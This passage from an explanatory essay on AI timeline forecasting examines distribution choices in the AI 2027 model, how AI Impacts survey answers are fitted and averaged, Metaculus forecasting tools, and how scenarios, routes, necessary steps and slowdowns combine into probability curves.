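|---|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 10% less time | 2.4 | 3.1 | 3.4 |
| Every doubling takes the same time | 3.5 | 6.1 | 8.7 |
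| Each doubling takes 10% more time | 5.4 | 14 | 30 |

The middle row is symmetric because it is a bell curve. In the top row, the very large uncertainty about the requirement shrinks to a single year. The bottom row has only a 10% weight but supplies much of the late tail.

In the second method the gaps add, and a sum of lognormals isn't lognormal either. Lifland's estimates for the six later gaps, in months, were:

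| Gap | 80% interval | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large codebases | 0.5 to 18 | 3.0 | 8.0 |
| Work without ready-made feedback | 0.8 to 45 | 6.0 | 21 |
| Several interacting projects | 0.5 to 4 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| Specialised skills | 0.5 to 6 | 1.7 | 2.8 |
| Cost and speed | 1 to 48 | 6.9 | 22 |
| Anything else | 1 to 30 | 5.5 | 13 |

The medians add up to about two years and the means to almost six. If the gaps were independent, the median total would be well above two years, because one long gap can make the whole sequence long. If they were perfectly correlated, the median total would equal the sum of the medians, but the 80% interval would run from 4 months to more than 12 years. Lifland and Jurkovic chose a positive correlation, reasoning that if one of these abilities proves hard to achieve, the others probably will too.

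To estimate the interval for feedback, Lifland first guessed that taking away repeated attempts and intermediate scores would set AI back by 1 to 18 months. He multiplied this by 2 to 10, because real tasks are even harder to evaluate, and then by 10% to 50%, because earlier gaps would have covered much of the distance. Three independent lognormals with those ranges give 0.7 to 27 months. Lifland instead used a range of roughly 0.8 to 45 months, which he got from OpenAI's o3-mini model and kept because it seemed about right. Multiplying uncertain factors is a good reason to use a lognormal shape, but the width of this interval is a guess.

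In Lifland's revised forecasts of May 2025, the simulated dates are skewed late even on a logarithmic scale. The first method gave a 10% date of April 2026 and a median of February 2029. A lognormal through those dates would reach 90% in about 2040, but the simulation reached it in 2052. For the second method, the lognormal would reach 90% in the mid-2050s, but the simulation reached it in 2095.

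### Growth that reaches infinity

The most disputed part of the model was the pattern in which each doubling takes 10% less time. If the first doubling takes t₁ and each later one takes d times as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings take

t₁ + t₁d + t₁d² + … = t₁/(1 − d)

With t₁ = 4.5 months and d = 0.9, the time horizon becomes infinite after 45 months. The starting time horizon doesn't appear in the formula. A reader who replaced the 15-minute time horizon with 15 nanoseconds still got a median of 2035 and a most likely date in 2026.

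A critic who writes as titotal argued that this pattern had too little support for the weight it was given. Many curves fit the past data, and the original model treated the 10% reduction as known exactly, even though the end date is very sensitive to it. With a 5% reduction the curve reaches infinity in 90 months, and with a 15% reduction it does so in 30. The model therefore used wide distributions for quantities that hardly affected the date in these runs, but a fixed value for one that affected it a lot. Cotra's forecast had the same fault in its treatment of growth.

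In *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* (December 2025), the forecasters agreed that many curves fit the data and that their thinking had been underdeveloped, but by then they believed that 45% had been too low. Lifland gave two reasons. First, an AI that is better than people at tasks of every length has an infinite time horizon by definition, and it can only reach that with finite computing power if growth is faster than exponential. Second, long tasks share many skills, such as planning and correcting mistakes, so going from 1,000 to 2,000 years should take less new learning than going from one minute to two.

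The first argument depends on how one measures the time horizon. If even a superhuman AI succeeds less often as tasks get longer, its time horizon at 80% success may stay finite. Lifland considered this less likely but possible. Neither argument establishes how large the reduction should be. When Lifland estimated the difficulty of successive doublings without looking at the formula, the estimates suggested the formula speeds up too much at short time horizons.

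Lifland answered on the starting point that anyone who lowers the estimate of today's time horizon should also lengthen the estimate of today's doubling time, because the curve ties the speed of doubling to the AI's ability. That is a fair defence of the curve, but it means nobody can test the model by changing one input at a time.

In the May revision, adding uncertainty about the reduction moved the median by only a month. Together, the corrections to the first method moved Lifland's median from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered the chance of arrival by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%. The largest changes were to the estimate of how much AI speeds up research, including the fix for a coding error that had shifted the median by nine months. The group has since replaced the model.

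### Do lognormals exaggerate fast progress?

Another reader objected to using lognormals for doubling times. If growth fluctuates at random around a steady average, the time to double once follows an inverse Gaussian distribution. The reader argued that a lognormal with the same mean and variance gives far too much probability to extremely short doubling times, and so makes early dates look more likely than they are.

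The forecasters plotted the two curves for the interval of 2.5 to 9 months and found them nearly identical. They are. The chance of a doubling time under two months is 4.2% with the lognormal and 4.1% with the inverse Gaussian. The reader then narrowed the complaint to the second method, which uses a separate doubling time for the period after AI matches the best scores on RE-Bench. Its 80% interval is 0.5 to 18 months, and there the families do differ:

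| Chance that the doubling time is below | Lognormal | Inverse Gaussian, same mean and variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 months | 0.7% | 0.03% |
| 0.25 months | 3.8% | 2.6% |
| 0.5 months | 10% | 12% |
| 1 month | 22% | 29% |

The lognormal gives more probability than the inverse Gaussian to doubling times below about eleven days. For longer cutoffs that still count as fast progress, the inverse Gaussian gives more probability to doubling times below the cutoff, and its median is 2.1 months rather than 3. Doubling times under eleven days make little difference to the date. At the median inputs, this stage needs about five doublings, which take less than two months at eleven days each, so even instantaneous doublings would save less than two months.

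The reader's better point was that the distribution is too wide at the fast end. The mean rises from 5.4 months for the first doubling time to 8.0 for the second, but the 10% point drops from 2.5 months to 0.5, so the added uncertainty makes very fast progress five times faster even though average progress is slower. Lifland and Jurkovic had widened the interval partly because the trend might change before then and partly because RE-Bench tasks differ from METR's other tasks, and they combined these adjustments by intuition. The reader suggested keeping the median and cutting back the fast end, which would delay the earliest dates without much effect on the middle of the forecast.

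Another reason to prefer the lognormal here is that the forecasters were unsure about the average speed itself. An inverse Gaussian describes the random variation in how long one doubling takes when the average speed is known. Over sixteen doublings, the fast and slow ones would largely cancel out. Because the average speed was uncertain, the program drew one doubling time for each run and used it throughout, so nothing cancels out. A lognormal treats speed and doubling time alike, because if one is lognormal, so is the other.

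### Are the tails too thin?

One respondent in *What's a good probability distribution family to use for AGI timelines?*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, had the opposite worry. They called the lognormal "a good first guess" but thought its tails were too small at both ends. They suggested three other families and guessed that even the best model built from causes such as hardware and economics would put only two to four times as much probability on what actually happens as a simple formula would, an advantage of one or two bits.

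Of the three suggestions, only the log-logistic thickens both tails. In the example with a median of 6 years, it gives a 1% chance of arrival within seven months and a 1% chance of a wait longer than sixty years, while the lognormal gives 0.4% for each. The Erlang distribution, a gamma with a whole number of stages, raises the early tail but has a much thinner late one. The Fréchet distribution, which describes the largest of many random quantities, has a thinner early tail and a thicker late one. Fitted to the same two points, it gives a 0.7% chance of arrival in the first year, compared with the lognormal's 1.8%, and an 11% chance of no arrival within thirty years.

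Published forecasts partly support the complaint about the late tail. A lognormal's median is the geometric mean of its 10% and 90% dates, measured from today. Kokotajlo's forecast from early 2026 roughly fits this pattern, with a 10% date after one year, a median of just under 5 years, and a 90% date some time after 24 years. Ord's 10% date of 3 years and median of 12 would give a lognormal 90% date of 48 years, but Ord put it at 100.

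A log-logistic would also give 48 years, because it is symmetric on a logarithmic scale too. A Fréchet curve gives 106 years. It could arise if a milestone needs many things in place and so must wait for the slowest of them. But it puts only about 0.3% probability on the first year, which is hard to reconcile with Ord's refusal to rule out arrival within nine months.

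## How do survey answers become probability curves?

Lifland and Jurkovic chose lognormals for their own forecast, but survey respondents rarely choose a curve. Each respondent enters three numbers, and an analyst fits a curve to those numbers. The published forecast is an average of the fitted curves, which the respondents never see.

The best-known surveys of this kind come from AI Impacts, a research group that asks people who publish at leading AI conferences when machines will reach various milestones. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) set out the method and reported answers from 352 respondents. AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2022 and 2023, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported the 2023 results from 2,778 respondents.

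### One respondent's three answers

The main milestone is "high-level machine intelligence", the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In 2023, a random half of the respondents answered fixed-probability questions, which asked how many years it would take for the chance of arrival to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half answered fixed-year questions, which asked for the chance of arrival within 10, 20 and 40 years.

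A respondent who gave the median answer to each fixed-probability question would have answered 5, 20 and 50 years. The analysts treat these answers as three points on F(t) and fit a gamma distribution to them by least squares, which minimises the sum of the squared differences between the stated probabilities and those on the curve. A gamma curve with a shape of 1.5 and a median of 20 years gives 10%, 50% and 88% at the three dates, so these answers are easy to fit.

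The curve also implies details that the respondent never gave. Its hazard rate starts at zero and climbs towards 0.06 a year, and it gives a 0.8% chance of a wait longer than a century. A Weibull curve with a shape of 1.36 fits the same answers about equally well, with probabilities of 10%, 50% and 91%, but gives only a 0.2% chance of waiting that long.

Finally, the analysts average the curves by taking the mean of all respondents' cumulative probabilities for each future year, giving the two question formats equal weight. The average curve from the 2023 survey reaches 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047.

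Those dates are now outdated. The same calculation had given a median of 2060 a year earlier, and by November 2026 the AI Futures Project was assigning substantial probability to expert-level AI before 2028. The method still matters because anyone who quotes a survey median relies on it.

### When the curve misses an answer

A gamma distribution has two parameters, so it can match any two of a respondent's answers but usually not all three. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, re-examined the 2023 answers and found that the worst fits matched two answers well but barely reflected the third, which was always the 10% or the 90% answer. One respondent had given a 90% chance of arrival within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%, which multiplied the odds by 777.

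Squared error allows this because it hardly penalises false certainty. Raising a stated 90% all the way to 100% adds 0.1² = 0.01 to the total, exactly as much as raising a stated 50% to 60%. Adamczewski recommends log loss instead:

log loss = −[p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q)]

Here p is the stated probability and q is the probability on the curve. If p is 0.9, the loss grows without limit as q approaches 1. Moving q from a stated 90% to 99.98% increases the loss about 26 times as much as moving it from a stated 50% to 60%.

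Suppose a respondent answers 15, 30 and 150 years. The table compares two gamma curves for that person.

| | Stated | Gamma, shape 4.5 | Gamma, shape 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance within 15 years | 10% | 10% | 16% |
| Chance within 30 years | 50% | 50% | 37% |
| Chance within 150 years | 90% | 99.9996% | 96% |
| Sum of squared errors | – | 0.010 | 0.026 |
| Log loss above the minimum | – | 0.92 | 0.10 |

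The first curve has the lower squared error, but it shrinks a one-in-ten chance of a very long wait to about four in a million. The second has the lower log loss and keeps some of the late tail, but it gets the median wrong. Neither curve describes the respondent's beliefs well.

Answers of "never" have the same problem. Grace and colleagues replaced them with 100 million years and found that the exact number made no difference, which isn't surprising. Suppose someone gives 10% in 20 years and 50% in 50 years, and thinks the chance will never reach 90%. A gamma curve through the first two points is at almost 100% long before year 100 million, and missing the 90% point adds only 0.01 to the squared error. Someone who seriously doubts that the milestone will ever arrive is therefore counted in the average as being sure it will.

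*Forecasting transformative AI*, Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee's survey at three AI conferences in 2018, used the same gamma fit but treated any answer above 5,000 years as "never". Fifteen of the 164 people who completed it gave at least one such answer. The analysts apparently left these answers out of the curves, which also lowers the probability given to late dates. It would be safer to ask for the probability of "never" separately and fit the curve to the rest.

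### Curves that match all three answers

Adamczewski preferred his own proprietary "flexible" curves, which pass through every point a respondent gives. He knew of no standard three-parameter family that could match any three points. Such families do exist for fixed-probability answers. *Quantile-Parameterized Distributions for Expert Knowledge Elicitation* (Perepolkin, Lindström and Sahlin, 2025) reviews several whose parameters are the median and two symmetric percentiles, such as the 10% and 90% dates.

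The Myerson distribution is one of these. When it is right-skewed, it is a lognormal with a movable starting point, and the three answers determine where it starts:

start = q₂ − (q₃ − q₂)/(β − 1), where β = (q₃ − q₂)/(q₂ − q₁)

The q's are the 10%, 50% and 90% dates. For answers of 15, 30 and 150 years, β is 8 and the curve starts at 12.9 years, so it rules out any earlier arrival. For answers of 5, 20 and 50 years, the curve starts ten years ago and puts about 2% of the probability before today. So a curve that fits all three answers exactly can still misrepresent what the respondent believes about other dates. The Johnson family in the same review avoids both problems by letting the analyst fix the lower bound at today.

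These formulas don't help with fixed-year answers such as 10%, 30% and 50%, because those percentiles aren't symmetric around the median. Fitting such answers exactly requires interpolation or a different distribution family.

### What changes the headline date?

The choice of curve hardly affected the survey's average result. Adamczewski tried gamma, Weibull and generalised gamma distributions, each with both loss functions, as well as his exact curves. He doesn't fully understand why the average changed so little, but points out that most of the individual fits were acceptable.

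Averaging also helps to explain it. He estimated that squared error produced extremely poor fits for more than 15% of the answers. If the fitted curves for 15% of respondents each left out a 10% chance of a very late date, the average curve would rise by only 1.5 percentage points at those dates.

That is small next to a median but can be large in the tail. If the true average chance of a wait longer than 300 years were 3%, losing 1.5 points would halve it. The early tail can also be inaccurate. In one of the poor fits, the odds at the 10% point were off by a factor of 13. A government that wants to know the chance of arrival within two years, or a researcher studying one sceptic's curve, should use the raw answers.

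The method of averaging had a much larger effect. Grace and colleagues had used the mean of the respondents' probabilities from the start. Adamczewski used the median, partly for convenience, because taking the median probability for each year gives the same curve as taking the median year for each probability.

Suppose five people give chances of 1%, 2%, 5%, 40% and 90% for some early year. The mean is 28% and the median is 5%. For a later year they give 30%, 85%, 95%, 99% and 100%, so the mean is 82% and the median is 95%. The median curve starts lower and finishes higher than the mean curve, a pattern Adamczewski found for every milestone he plotted. The median curve is steeper because it ignores how far the minority is from everyone else. The mean curve is a mixture of the respondents' curves, so disagreement between them makes it wider.

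The wording of the question mattered just as much. AI Impacts asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every task, and others when machines would be able to do every occupation. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the occupation milestone should come no later than the task milestone. Yet the published medians were 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations.

The two sets of questions differed slightly. Only people asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. People asked about occupations first had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, shop salespeople and AI researchers, and then name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Grace and colleagues don't know which difference, if any, explains the 69-year gap.

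Adamczewski pooled the two sets of answers with equal weight because he worried that readers would otherwise choose the date they liked. A small check supported this worry. Of seven articles that cited either result, six gave only the date for tasks and none gave only the date for occupations.

The next table uses the dates from his reanalysis, where the median for occupations is 2110 instead of 2116. Each hazard rate is an average over the interval between one date and the next, starting from 2023.

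| Curve | 20%, 50% and 80% dates | Hazard rate up to the 20% date | From 20% to 50% | From 50% to 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks, mean of gamma curves | 2031, 2047, 2110 | 0.028 | 0.029 | 0.015 |
| Occupations, mean of gamma curves | 2051, 2110, 2843 | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0.001 |
| Both, median of exact curves | 2048, 2073, 2103 | 0.009 | 0.019 | 0.031 |

The hazard rate stays level and then falls with the mean, but more than triples with the median. Pooling the questions doesn't explain the difference, because a simple average of the first two curves would also have a falling rate. So the same survey can seem to support a rising or a falling hazard rate, depending on how the analyst combines the answers.

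This makes an aggregate curve poor evidence for any distribution family. The long tail on the mean curve largely reflects the number of sceptics in the sample rather than how any one researcher expects the chance to change over time. Opinion on occupations was so divided that for 2080 and 2100 the answers formed two clusters, one near 0% and the other near 100%.

Adamczewski rated the switch to medians as having a high impact on the numbers, but had "very low" confidence that it was an improvement. Adamczewski had high confidence that exact curves were an improvement, but rated their impact as minimal. A planner who can't tell which researchers are right is probably better off with the mean, because the median discards the possibility that the minority is right. The median better describes a typical respondent.

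He also considered the geometric mean of odds, which gives more weight to extreme views. If one person says 10% and another says 1%, this method gives 3.2%. If the second person says 0.1% instead, the result falls to 1.0%, while the ordinary mean only falls from 5.5% to 5.05%. But a single answer of 0% or 100% can force the geometric mean to the same extreme, and many respondents gave such answers.

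Averaging the years works even worse. Respondents' mean estimate of the time until a 90% chance of machines doing every task was about 457,000 years, because some had answered "never".

He chose to show how much the respondents disagreed. In the pooled data, the middle half of them gave probabilities from 1% to 60% for full automation by 2048. Earlier charts had shown a 95% confidence interval around the mean, which is narrow because the sample is large. A casual reader could easily mistake that narrow interval for agreement among the experts.

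### Asking for a date or a probability

The two question formats are logically equivalent, but people answer them differently. In 2023, the median for tasks was 17 years from the fixed-probability answers and 34 years from the fixed-year answers. Typical answers to the two formats also give curves with different shapes. Respondents asked for probabilities at 10, 20 and 40 years gave median answers of 10%, 30% and 50%, while the gamma curve for the respondent who answered 5, 20 and 50 years gives 24%, 50% and 81% for the same dates.

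Fixed-year questions also produced later dates in the earlier AI Impacts surveys, so it would be tempting to apply a standard correction. A more recent survey suggests that this would be a mistake. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) asked AI researchers and members of the public when AI systems with subjective experience would exist. That is a different sort of milestone, but the survey also used both formats and fitted a curve to each person's answers. These are the mean probabilities for the AI researchers:

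| By the year | Fixed dates | Fixed probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 18% | 4% |
| 2030 | 30% | 15% |
| 2034 | 36% | 26% |
| 2050 | 49% | 52% |
| 2060 | 54% | 60% |

Here the fixed dates made early arrival look more likely, and the two curves cross shortly before 2050. The format changed the spread of the forecast much more than its median. One possible reason is that people who have to type in a percentage avoid numbers close to 0 or 100, which flattens the curve at both ends. This can't fully explain the difference, though, because half of the respondents in the AI Impacts survey gave a chance of 2% or less that machines would do every occupation within 20 years.

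Some evidence favours asking for dates (quantiles) rather than probabilities. In a conference poster, Ma (2024) compared the two formats on five sets of forecasting questions, each used in two surveys. Cronbach's alpha, which is higher when the same people tend to forecast better across the questions in a set, ranged from 0.54 to 0.76 for quantiles and from 0.06 to 0.56 for probabilities. It was higher for quantiles in all ten comparisons. The quantile format therefore seems to measure skill more reliably, but this doesn't show which format gives the more accurate date for an AI milestone. Until that is known, the gap between the formats is a reasonable minimum for the uncertainty in a survey's result.

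### Drawing a distribution on a forecasting platform

Forecasting platforms let people see the curve before they submit it, which removes one problem with surveys, but the software still restricts the curve's shape. On Metaculus, a forecaster drags a slider to move and stretch a bell curve over a range of dates.

The curve used to be a normal distribution. Metaculus' *Numerical question updates* announced a change to the logistic distribution, which is also symmetric but has thicker tails. With a median of m and a scale of s, its cumulative probability and hazard rate are

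F(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−(t − m)/s))  and  h(t) = F(t)/s

The hazard rate rises, then levels off at 1/s. The Swift Centre, another forecasting group, also starts its users with a logistic curve but lets them switch to drawing freehand.

The person who writes the question can change the distribution family, without mentioning it, by choosing the scale. For example, a symmetric logistic curve on a logarithmic date scale is a log-logistic curve in ordinary years. Ought, a non-profit that built forecasting tools, had to write separate code for Metaculus questions with ordinary and logarithmic scales. The table compares the two scales for the earlier example of 10% within two years and 50% within six, assuming that the logarithmic scale measures time from today and the software doesn't trim either curve.

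| | Ordinary scale | Logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| Probability before today | 3.6% | none |
| 90% date (years from now) | 10 | 18 |
| Chance of arrival in year 13, if not yet | 41% | 12% |
| Chance of a wait longer than 20 years | 0.05% | 8% |

Both curves look like the same symmetric hump on the screen. Someone who checks only the first two dates could easily accept either one, but their recorded view about a long delay would be very different depending on which they accepted.

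The last row matters most if the question's range ends after 20 years. If the upper bound is closed, all of the probability has to fall inside the range, so the forecaster can't express a longer wait. An open bound lets some of it fall outside, but when Metaculus introduced open bounds, users couldn't set that share directly, because it followed from the curve they had drawn inside the range. A forecaster who narrowed the curve to show confidence about the 2030s would also have lowered the chance of "after 2100 or never", perhaps without meaning to.

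Metaculus later let users combine several bell curves with different weights. Its *New feature* explained that some forecasts need fat tails or two separate peaks. A forecaster who gives 10% of the weight to a second curve centred well beyond the range now leaves about 10% outside it, whatever the first curve looks like. Forecasters who use the Metaculus API have even more freedom because it accepts 201 points on F(t), although at least 0.1% of the probability must lie beyond an open bound.

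Even so, nobody can recover the far tail from these forecasts. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* explains that the site collects only the total probability outside the range, not a curve. A forecaster who expects the milestone just after the last date and one who thinks it will never happen can submit identical forecasts.

To prevent extreme scores, Metaculus adds about 1% probability, spread evenly across the range, to every forecast. On a logarithmic scale, much of that 1% falls in the first few years, so a very small chance of arrival next year may come from the software rather than the forecasters. The site then publishes a median of its users' forecasts, with more weight on recent ones. As with the AI Impacts answers, a median can hide a minority who expect the milestone very early or very late.

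## How should scenarios, routes and necessary steps be combined?

Averaging several curves makes sense if each describes a scenario that might be true. But a forecaster may also have several curves because the milestone can be reached in more than one way, or because it depends on several achievements. Suppose two curves have constant hazard rates of 0.40 and 0.05 a year.

- In a mixture, one of two scenarios is true and the forecaster doesn't know which. The forecaster averages the densities, which also averages the survival functions: S = w₁S₁ + w₂S₂, where the w's are the weights.
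- With alternative routes, researchers pursue both and the first success sets the date. The milestone is still missing only if both routes have failed so far. If they are independent, S = S₁ × S₂, which means that the hazard rates add.
- With necessary steps, the milestone needs both achievements and the last one sets the date. If they are independent, F = F₁ × F₂.

| Structure | Chance within 3 years | Median wait (years) | Hazard rate now | After 3 years without arrival | After 10 years |
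|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture with equal weights | 42% | 4.2 | 0.225 | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| Alternative routes | 74% | 1.5 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Necessary steps, pursued at the same time | 10% | 14 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Necessary steps, one after the other | 6% | 17 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.05 |

### Updating the weights of a mixture

The fast scenario has a 30% chance of lasting three years without an arrival, and the slow one has an 86% chance. After three such years, Bayes' rule cuts the weight on the fast scenario from 50% to 26%. The overall hazard rate is then 0.26 × 0.40 + 0.74 × 0.05, or about 0.14. In general,

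h(t) = Σ wᵢ(t) hᵢ(t), with wᵢ(t) = wᵢSᵢ(t)/S(t)

If the rate within each scenario rises instead of staying constant, the overall rate can rise, fall as the fast scenario becomes less likely, and then rise again.

Davidson at first thought it might be better to leave the weights unchanged, but an example with a red button changed his mind. Someone puts 50% on the view that each press has an even chance of making a popping sound, and 50% on the view that the button never makes one. The first press therefore has a 25% chance of a pop. If the weights never change, the second and third presses also have a 25% chance, and the chance of at least one pop in three presses is 1 − 0.75³, or 58%. This contradicts the person's 50% weight on the button never popping, and a bookmaker could exploit the contradiction with a set of bets that the person is certain to lose. If the person instead updates the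 weights after each silent press, the chances for successive presses are 1/4, 1/6 and 1/10, and the chance of at least one pop is 44%.

The error is easy to make with yearly probabilities of AGI. Davidson gave equal weight to first-year probabilities of 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1000 for a field that started in 1956. The chance of AGI by 2036 is 9.5% if those weights stay fixed, but 5.4% if they are updated, because 64 years of failure reduce the weight on 1/10 from a third to 7%. With only 1/100 and 1/1000, updating lowers the chance less, from 5.2% to 4.4%. Averaging whole survival curves updates the weights automatically, while a forecaster who averages hazard rates has to update them separately each year.

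Other evidence can move the weights much faster than the passage of time does. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues took the thousands of futures simulated by their existing model and kept only those that matched a new estimate from METR. The estimate implied that AI had already sped up progress at Anthropic to 1.7 times its historical rate. The median date for an AI that outperforms a company's whole human research staff became February 2027. The date was later when the futures also had to match an estimate of 1.2 times for May, because this implied slower growth in the speed-up.

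The result of this kind of filtering depends on which futures are in the starting set. Three months earlier, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4% chance under even the most aggressive version of the model. When the evidence is that surprising, the true scenario may be missing from the mixture. Lifland and colleagues looked for faults in the model and also made several simpler extrapolations, which gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028.

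### Alternative routes

Epoch AI's review of timeline forecasts includes a model of when scientists could run a detailed emulation of a human brain, which gives a 25% chance by 2050. Cotra's biological anchors, which concern AI trained by machine learning, gave 47% by the same year. If both routes lead to transformative AI and are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds by 2050 is 1 − 0.53 × 0.75, or 60%. An equal mixture of the two forecasts gives 36%, which is lower than the chance from machine learning alone, even though adding a second route can't delay the first success.

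Epoch AI averaged the two with three other models but gave brain emulation only 3% of the weight. It also doubted that the routes are independent, since investors would have less reason to fund brain emulation if machine learning were doing well.

Routes that depend on some of the same things raise the overall chance of success less than independent routes with the same hazard rates would. Two routes that each have a 10% chance of success within five years have a combined chance of 19% if they are independent. If both need only the same missing idea, the combined chance is 10%.

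### Necessary steps

When several steps are all necessary, shared causes have the opposite effect and make the date earlier. Brain emulation needs sufficient computing power, a project that can afford it, good enough brain scans and enough neuroscience to interpret them. The model draws a date for each independently and takes the latest. As Epoch AI points out, better scans would probably speed up the neuroscience, so the steps should finish closer together than independent draws imply.

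Davidson shows how much depends on this. Suppose that in 2020 a known number of steps towards AGI remained, that researchers had worked on each since 1956, and that Laplace's rule applies to each separately.

| Steps remaining in 2020 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of AGI by 2036 | 20% | 4% | 0.8% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Chance by 2120 | 61% | 37% | 22% | 14% | 8% |

Davidson uses an example to show how strong the independence assumption is. If AGI requires three independent steps, each with a 20% chance of being completed by 2036, the chance of completing all three by then is 0.8%. Independence would give the same result if AGI required a thousand steps and researchers had already completed 997 of them. That is implausible, because 997 successes would suggest that the last three steps are achievable too.

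A common cause can undo much of the reduction. Suppose there is a one-in-four chance that research is entering a fast period, in which each step independently has a 74% chance of being completed by 2036, and that otherwise each has a 2% chance. Each step still has a 20% chance overall, but the chance of completing all three is 10%, more than twelve times the 0.8% it would be if the steps were fully independent.

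The low answers also require the forecaster to know that several steps remain. Davidson tried models with different total numbers of steps, without assuming how many were complete, and kept the chance of AGI in the first hundred years at about 25%. The chance by 2036 was 4.2% with one step, 5.4% with two and 6.9% with a hundred. It rose with the number of steps because a project with many steps almost never finishes in its first decades, so the same total probability is concentrated in later years. In a multi-step model, the yearly chance starts very low, climbs, overtakes that of the single-step model after 25 to 50 years and then slowly declines. If the steps have to come one after another, the early period of low probability lasts longer.

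### Ten steps to 0.4%

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) gives the best-known low estimate from necessary steps. Sanders was then a research engineer at OpenAI. Its milestone is AI that does nearly all valuable work, including physical work, for less than $25 an hour.

| Step, given the ones before it | Chance by 2043 |
|---|---|
| Algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% |
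| A way for AI to learn faster than people do | 40% |
| Running costs below $25 an hour | 16% |
| Cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% |
| A massive increase in chip and power production | 46% |
| No derailment by regulation | 70% |
| No delay caused by AI itself | 90% |
| No derailment by war | 70% |
| No derailment by pandemic | 90% |
| No derailment by depression | 95% |

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders multiply ten probabilities and get 0.4%. They concede that multiplying that many will nearly always produce a small number. The geometric mean of their ten probabilities is 58%, and ten steps at 80% each would give 11%.

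Multiplying step probabilities is valid even when the steps depend on each other, as long as each probability is conditional on success in the steps before it. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say theirs are. For example, they expect much faster construction of chip factories, but also more war and regulation, in a world on course for transformative AGI. They also argue that the steps are general enough to cover any likely route.

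The 16% for running costs is the hardest to defend as a conditional probability. It comes from comparing an estimate of the brain's computation, give or take four orders of magnitude, with expected improvements in hardware. But this third step assumes that AI that learns faster than people already exists. Its developers must have trained and run many versions of it, which would be very difficult if it needed ten thousand times the computation of a brain. Success in the first two steps is therefore evidence that the third is easier than it looked in 2023.

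The derailment steps together give a 38% chance of avoiding every derailment over twenty years, but a derailment matters only if it happens before everything else is ready. If everything else were ready after ten years and the risk were spread evenly over the twenty, the chance would be 61%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders could reply that much of the danger comes late, since they expect the invention of AGI itself to provoke wars and regulation.

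Events since 2023 have made the early steps look more likely than they were estimated to be. Algorithms and fast learning together had an estimated 24% chance by 2043, which is already lower than the 35–65% chance that Lifland and colleagues give to expert-level AI before 2028 without a deliberate slowdown. AI computing power has continued to grow quickly, and none of the five derailments has stopped it. METR guessed that AI itself was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration at Anthropic, so progress on one software step appears to speed up the next.

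Raising the first two steps to a combined 90% only increases the final probability to 1.5%. Raising the cost step to 80% as well gives 7.5%. The robot and chip production steps still keep the probability low, and faster software research is weaker evidence about those steps. The 0.4% estimate now looks much too low, but a forecaster could still reasonably expect AI to master office work many years before it does most physical work cheaply.

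### A chance of "never"

A mixture can include a scenario in which the milestone never arrives. If its weight is p and S₀ is the survival function for the other scenarios, then

S(t) = p + (1 − p) S₀(t)

The weight on "never" rises to p/S(t) as years pass without the milestone, and the overall hazard rate eventually falls towards zero. Even a small p matters after a long delay. The earlier bell curve was centred on 2032 with a standard deviation of three years. If we add a 5% chance of "never" and the milestone hasn't arrived by 2038, the weight on "never" rises to 70%. The chance of arrival in the following year is then 17%, compared with 57% under the bell curve alone.

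Davidson initially assigned a 10–20% probability to AGI being impossible. If that probability is 20% in 1956 and the first-year probability of AGI is 1/300, the failure to develop AGI by 2020 raises the probability that it is impossible to only 23%. If the first-year probability is 1/10, the probability that AGI is impossible rises to 67%, and allowing for this possibility lowers the chance of AGI by 2036 from 18% to 5.9%. Davidson considered such a large update implausible and took it as a reason to reject such high first-year probabilities.

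"Impossible" and "never built" need separate weights because they depend on different evidence. Davidson notes that human beings prove general intelligence is possible. Better AI systems reduce the remaining doubt, but they don't reduce the chance of a permanent ban and may increase it.

### A deliberate slowdown

Lifland and colleagues forecast a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown in AI development. Their call for a pause or substantial slowdown in the same article is therefore consistent with the forecast. To get the overall probability that the AI will exist by the end of 2027, a reader has to adjust their figures for the chance of a slowdown and its likely effect.

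A slowdown is a competing event, meaning one that can happen first and change what follows. If arrival has a constant hazard rate h and a slowdown has an independent constant rate r, the chance that the milestone arrives by time t with no slowdown before it is

h/(h + r) × [1 − exp(−(h + r)t)]

Suppose the arrival rate h is 0.40 a year, the rate r at which a slowdown begins is 0.10 a year, and a slowdown would cut the arrival rate to 0.05. If no slowdown occurs, the probability of arrival is 70% within three years and 98% within ten. The unconditional probabilities, which include arrivals after a slowdown, are 64% and 86%. The possibility of a slowdown lowers the three-year probability by only 6 percentage points, but it raises the chance of waiting more than ten years from 2% to 14%.

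Assuming independence probably understates the effect of a slowdown on early dates, because governments are most likely to intervene when powerful AI looks close, as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders argued about regulation. If r rose to 0.40 in the fast scenario, the milestone would have only an even chance of arriving before a slowdown.

This dependence also makes forecasts harder to score. An engineer who removes a working pump from a test can treat it as a censored observation if the reason for removing it was unrelated to an approaching failure. A pause in AI development would not meet that condition if officials imposed it because the milestone was near. A forecast that assumed no slowdown would then be neither right nor wrong, so counting it as a miss would be unfair.

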